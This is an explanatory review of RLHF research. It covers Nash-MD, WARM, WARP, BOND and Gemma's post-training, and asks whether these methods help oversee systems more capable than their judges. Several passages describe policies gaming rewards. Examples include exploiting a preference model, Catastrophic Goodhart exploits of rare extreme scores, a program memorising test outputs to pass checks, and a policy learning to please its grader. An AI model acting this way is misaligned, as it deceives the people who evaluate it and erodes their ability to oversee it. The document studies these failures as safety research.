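An obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy learns to beat its own current answers. But in the example above, a policy that mostly gives A would learn to give C, then B, then A again. Many algorithms deal with this cycling by averaging all past policies, but storing that many language models is impractical.

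Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods) has the policy play against a blend of itself and the anchor. With step size $\eta$ and KL strength $\beta$, each update has two parts:

$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})\big)$$

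The first part pulls the policy slightly back towards the anchor. The second part then makes each answer more probable the more often it beats the blended policy. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitably shrinking step size, the policy after $T$ updates satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty included. The guarantee covers the latest policy, so developers don't need to keep the earlier ones.

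The proof offers little assurance about language models, however. It assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every possible answer, whereas the language-model version takes gradient steps based on sampled answers. Even if the bound applied, it would fall below 1 only after about 125,000 updates at the experiments' setting of $\beta = 0.008$, and the experiments ran for 10,000.

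### What the summarisation experiment found

The team trained policies on the TL;DR dataset that WARM also used. Their baselines were the SFT model and a conventional RLHF policy, which beat the SFT model in 99% of comparisons. For Nash-MD they varied how much of the SFT model went into the opponent, from none (self-play) to all (training only to beat the SFT model). The table shows how each policy did against the RLHF policy, first according to the preference model used in training, with an adjustment for KL divergence, and then according to PaLM 2 Large, a bigger Google model not used in training.

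| SFT share in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF, training model (%) | Win rate against RLHF, PaLM 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| 12.5% | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| 25% | 75.2 | 51.9 |
| 37.5% | 74.4 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| 62.5% | 45.0 | 43.6 |
| 75% | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| 100% | 16.7 | 14.8 |

Nash-MD did better than self-play and somewhat better than RLHF when its opponent included a small share of the SFT model. The best of several settings scored 59.8%, but the results on either side of it were uneven, which suggests that chance differences between training runs play a part. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to prove either approach superior, because the RLHF policy learned from a different and slightly less accurate model.

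Self-play had a large lead over RLHF when evaluated with the preference model used for training, but no lead when evaluated with PaLM 2. The KL adjustment may explain some of this discrepancy, but a policy that had learned to exploit its preference model would produce the same pattern. The results therefore do not clearly show that replacing scores with comparisons prevented reward hacking.

The policy trained only against the SFT model seems to have optimised its objective poorly, which is a simpler explanation than the "preference hacking" that Munos and colleagues suspect. In their own figures, it beat the SFT model less often than any other trained policy did, even by the KL-adjusted measure it was trained to maximise. It won 93.3% of the time, compared with 98.1% for self-play. Once a policy wins almost every comparison with a weak opponent, it may learn little from further comparisons.

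### What an equilibrium can guarantee

Errors in the preference model carry over to the equilibrium it defines. If the model wrongly predicts that a padded summary beats every alternative, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to always write padded summaries. Adding the penalty limits the damage, with the same trade-off as in ordinary RLHF.

Errors in the learned model are harmless if they don't change which answer wins, at least without a KL penalty. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that when one answer to a prompt would win a majority against every other, the equilibrium always gives that answer as long as the model identifies the majority correctly for each pair, even if its probabilities are far off. This is similar to BOND, which is unaffected by the size of score differences, and it has the same limit, since a model that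 gets a majority wrong can change the outcome.

Nash learning does not always represent diverse preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the unpenalised equilibrium is to give A every time, so the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. The equilibrium mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. Shi and colleagues prove that changing the game's payoffs cannot solve this in general, because no smooth function of the pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution.

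The case for Nash learning is stronger when the goal is to satisfy people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. Users choose between two answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a parameter $s$ sets how decisively they pick the one they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces. For large $s$, Nash learning has a distortion of about $s/2$, and no method can guarantee less if each user makes only one comparison. RLHF has a distortion of at least about $s$. Under a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $s$, and it can be unbounded if the compared answers are not sampled independently.

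At $s = 5$, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and Nash learning still guarantees about 40% of the best achievable average utility. These results assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately, so they don't cover the errors a preference model makes on unfamiliar prompts and answers, which are the errors reward hacking exploits. The theory therefore supports Nash learning as a way to combine different people's preferences, but provides little evidence about whether it resists hacking.

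### Later algorithms and the link to BOND

Later methods make the equilibrium easier to pursue. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) drops the blended opponent. It samples pairs of answers from the current policy, uses a preference model to pick the better answer in each pair, and fits the next policy with a squared loss on the preferred and rejected answers. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges, but finds a possible stability problem and adds a stabilising step.

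In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe exploration as a further difficulty, because a policy that learns only from its own samples may rarely try the answers that would be most useful to compare. They show that standard iterative training can become exponentially less efficient as the KL penalty weakens, and they propose a version that explores deliberately.

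BOND and Nash learning are closely related. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-N sampling converges to the equilibrium of a game in which each player maximises the expected logarithm of its answers' win rates. Nash learning uses the win rate itself. The two games have nearly the same solution when the KL penalty is weak, and without a penalty, repeated best-of-N sampling reaches a policy that solves both. In this analysis, however, the comparisons come from a single reward function, so preferences cannot form cycles. The unpenalised solution is then to give the highest-scoring answer, as ordinary reward maximisation would.

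Yang and colleagues use this connection to build WIND, an algorithm that needs less computation, and test it on Llama 3 8B against a variant of J-BOND. Over three rounds, WIND's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 7.99 to 8.20, while the J-BOND variant's fell from 7.86 to 7.78. They also analyze the effect of an inaccurate judge. If the judge's estimate for a pair can be off by up to $\delta$, the bound on the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the trained policy includes a term of $2\delta/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.05 adds 1 to the bound. More samples or training rounds do not reduce this term.

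## Do these results show that RLHF can scale to more capable systems?

These results only partly show that RLHF can scale to more capable systems. The experiments support the claim that developers can use extra training compute to produce higher-scoring models, but they give little evidence that people could supervise a system whose work they cannot assess.

Researchers use "scaling" for at least three aims: turning more compute into better models, getting more improvement from each human judgement, and overseeing systems more capable than whoever judges them. WARM, WARP and BOND mostly concern compute. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from a different Google DeepMind team, concerns human judgements. None of Bachem's five papers tests oversight of a system more capable than its judge.

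### The case for spending more on training

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARP requires more training compute, but they consider this "a feature rather than a bug". In pre-training, developers have reliably improved models by using more compute. RLHF has traditionally used little, and training longer against the same reward model tends to cause reward hacking or forgetting. If merging limits these problems, using more compute for RLHF becomes worthwhile too. The policies can also train in parallel on separate machines. In the experiments, merging more policies, up to the maximum of five tested, improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

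The finished model needs no extra compute to run, and the saving over best-of-16 sampling grows with use. To answer a million requests, a service using best-of-16 has to generate 16 million answers, while a policy that has learned to match it generates one million. The developer has to train that policy only once.

In a summarisation test of BOND, Sessa and colleagues compared runs that imitated a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target with runs that repeatedly imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 of a moving anchor. The fixed runs levelled off, sooner for smaller N, while the repeated runs kept gaining reward. But the reward at a given KL divergence was essentially the same for both, so the repeated runs only went further along the same reward-KL curve. The extra compute is worthwhile as long as the reward remains accurate.

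### Use in Google's Gemma models

Google has used several of these methods in released models, which is good evidence that they are practical. The first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), describes an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and a new reinforcement learning algorithm. To tune training and limit reward hacking, the team had a more capable model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models. Google then trained Gemma 1.1 with J-BOND.

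The next generation, described in *Gemma 2* (2024), used a similar algorithm but with a reward model about ten times the size of the policy. The team also trained the models on their own answers with a larger teacher, as in GKD, and averaged models from runs with different settings, citing Ramé and colleagues. The report doesn't mention WARP's repeated rounds. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explicitly names improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. The averaged reward models learned from human feedback, while separate rewards used code execution results and the correctness of mathematical answers.

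Neither report shows how much these methods contributed, because the controlled comparisons test other choices, such as architecture and distillation during pre-training. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemma 3 27B had an Elo score of 1338 and Gemma 2 27B had 1220, so Gemma 3 would be expected to win about two thirds of direct comparisons between them.

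| Benchmark | Subject | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath | unpublished mathematics problems | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 9.2 | 10.0 |

The gains were by far the largest in mathematics, where the team could reward correct answers directly. This suggests that checkable rewards mattered a lot. But the two generations also differ in pre-training data and architecture, and distillation from a strong teacher could produce a similar pattern.

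*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models that reused part of the Gemma 3 set-up. They started from Gemma 3 and were trained on several automatic quality measures and a general reward model adapted from Gemma 3's post-training. Bachem also co-authored the Gemma 4 technical report, which *RewardExplainer* (2026) cites, but his authorship does not show which methods were used for that model. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports cover models of up to 27 billion parameters and do not establish that Google trains its larger Gemini models in the same way.

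### Amplification without a stronger overseer

WARP and BOND both invoke iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described it in 2018 in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. A person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into parts and gives them to copies of the current model. The person combines the results into a better answer, and the model is trained to produce that answer directly. The improved model then helps with harder questions. If the task is to check a long report, for example, one copy might check the figures and another the quotations. As the copies get better at checking, the combined answers improve, and the next model is trained on those better answers.

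In BOND, the amplification step consists of drawing several answers and comparing their rewards. The two procedures look alike when written side by side:

$$X_{t+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} \approx \mathrm{BestOfN}_{r}(\pi_t)$$

On the left, the next model $X_{t+1}$ imitates a person $H$ assisted by the current model $X_t$, so the overseer improves along with the model. On the right, the next policy imitates the best of N answers according to a fixed reward model $r$. If $r$ ranks a confident false statement above an honest "I don't know", it still does so in round ten, and the policy has had all those rounds to learn to make such statements.

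WARP also keeps its reward model fixed across rounds. Ramé and colleagues add a second analogy, presenting merging as an alternative to debate. In debate, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Ramé and colleagues suggest that merged policies communicate through their weights instead of through text. However, debate is meant to help the judge, who may recognise a false step in a proof that they would have overlooked if an opponent had not pointed it out. Averaging weights gives the judge no argument to read and does not reward any policy for exposing another's mistakes. The analogy holds in that several models can contribute to one result, but it does not extend to oversight.

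### Which problems can better methods solve?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the known difficulties of RLHF into tractable problems, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental problems, whose solutions would have to come from outside RLHF.

Most of the problems Bachem and the co-authors worked on belong to the tractable group. These include reward models that generalise badly from correct labels, which WARM addresses, and policies whose answers lose variety, one of the problems WARP addresses. The fundamental group includes the hacking of imperfect rewards, people's inability to evaluate difficult work, and how easily a policy can mislead them. It also includes the problem that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, which Nash learning addresses by not using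 a reward function.

The answer depends partly on whether RLHF includes methods in which AI models help the raters. Under either definition, difficult work is still hard to judge. Suppose raters compare two programs of 5,000 lines each. One is tidy but has a subtle security flaw, and the other is secure but looks messy. If the raters usually miss the flaw, they will usually choose the tidy program. Every reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preference, so averaging the models would not help. More compute would make the policy better at exploiting this error, and more labels from the same raters would only reinforce it.

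The experiments could hardly have revealed this problem because the judges in WARM and WARP were strong compared with the policies. That would not be true for a system more capable than its judges.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso raised a more technical objection in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper on when the KL penalty fails to prevent hacking. The answer depends on how rare extreme, undeserved scores are. Suppose the chance that an answer from the anchor scores above $s$ is $1/s^2$, and that all such scores are errors. A policy could copy the anchor almost all the time but, with a small probability $q$, give one of these answers. Then

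$$\text{gain in average reward} \gtrsim q\,s, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \le q \log(s^2)$$

With $s$ at one million and $q$ at one in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence stays below 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the policy is no more useful. If extreme scores are exponentially rare, with probability $e^{-s}$, the same change produces a KL divergence of about 10, and an ordinary penalty would discourage it.

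Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found results consistent with the safer, exponential case, so their objection applies more to future rewards than to current ones. The reassuring half of their theory also assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which would not hold for the tidy but insecure program. BOND's rank-based reward gives some protection against extreme scores.

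Bachem and his co-authors do not claim to have solved the fundamental problems of RLHF. Ramé and colleagues write that WARP leaves other critical challenges open, and they took a similar position on WARM. They add that if training continues in WARP's direction, developers will need to repeat their safety assessments as the model improves.

### When fixing one bias feeds another

Developers often correct known flaws one at a time, for example by penalising length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can backfire. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against an open reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change.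 In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the shift. Their explanation is that biases are correlated, so when one is no longer rewarded, training puts more pressure on the others.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained against it produces different ones. Two reward models can give the same scores to every answer in the set but different scores to answers that only the trained policy would write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They examined 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show which had happened. They recommend optimising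 at least two policies against the corrected reward, then tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as well as correctness.

WARM's experiments come close to this standard because the control reward scored summaries that the trained policies wrote. However, a single score cannot show which trait changed. When Ramé and colleagues added a length penalty in WARP, they measured length, reward and KL divergence, none of which would reveal overconfidence.

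Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) face a similar conflict between goals in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They correct their reward model to favour answers from which a decoder can recover what the prompt asked for, which discourages padding and flattery. But a refusal to help with a harmful request can look off-topic by that measure, so they switch the correction off when the preferred answer seems much less relevant than the rejected one.

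### More improvement from less human data

Recent work has made clearer progress on reducing the need for human data. The algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* collects new comparisons throughout training and updates the reward model and policy after every 64 prompts. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and the algorithm requests a judgement on the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. It estimates that uncertainty with 100 small networks that are attached to a shared language model and add less than 5% to its parameter count. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance.

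One argument for WARM is that it avoids the compute needed to run several full reward models. Small networks on a shared model weaken that argument because they need little compute and still reveal disagreement, although they probably share more errors than separately trained reward models do.

The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is a projection. The team fitted curves to its results and extended them to one million comparisons for the new algorithm and one billion for the conventional one. Instead of people, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices supplied every comparison and scored the finished policies. This is a reasonable way to measure how quickly a policy learns a given set of preferences, but it cannot show whether those preferences are sound. The team expects comparisons to become too difficult for people as answers grow more complex, and suggests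 that AI systems could help, for instance through debate.

Collecting labels during training also reduces distribution shift, which a larger fixed dataset may not do. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model trained only on the SFT model's answers can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited comparisons, if it cannot represent human preferences exactly. The paper's method needs no new labels. It gives more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the SFT model was. If each of two answers has become three times as probable, their comparison counts nine times as much. The method outperformed standard RLHF in summarisation and chatbot tests, but it cannot correct labellers' misjudgements.

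### Rewards from programs and AI graders

Developers can avoid learned rewards on tasks where a program can check the result. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, explains that the team did not use RLHF because a program could check the answer to every training prompt. The team therefore didn't need a reward model whose noise might dominate the learning signal.

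WARM adds little where answers can be checked automatically, because there is no learned reward to average. Nash learning is also unnecessary when an answer is either right or wrong. WARP and BOND remain useful, since in principle they work with any reward. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, and distilling best-of-16 would move the model towards that success rate in a single attempt. But the check must be sound. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised outputs passes the same tests as a correct program, and best-of-N sampling would select either.

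Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no such check, and AI graders are one alternative. One of the graders in *TranslateGemma Technical Report* was a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on human ratings of translations. Graders like this also learn from data, so the problems that motivated WARM apply to them too. A grader more capable than people could help with oversight by finding errors they miss, but developers would need a way to establish that it is reliable on work people cannot check.

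A policy may also learn to please its grader as a general aim. Even rare attempts to game the grading could encourage this, because each success is rewarded, which makes further attempts more likely. A more accurate reward model would narrow the gap between what the grader rewards and what people want, but it might not change which of the two the policy pursues when they differ.
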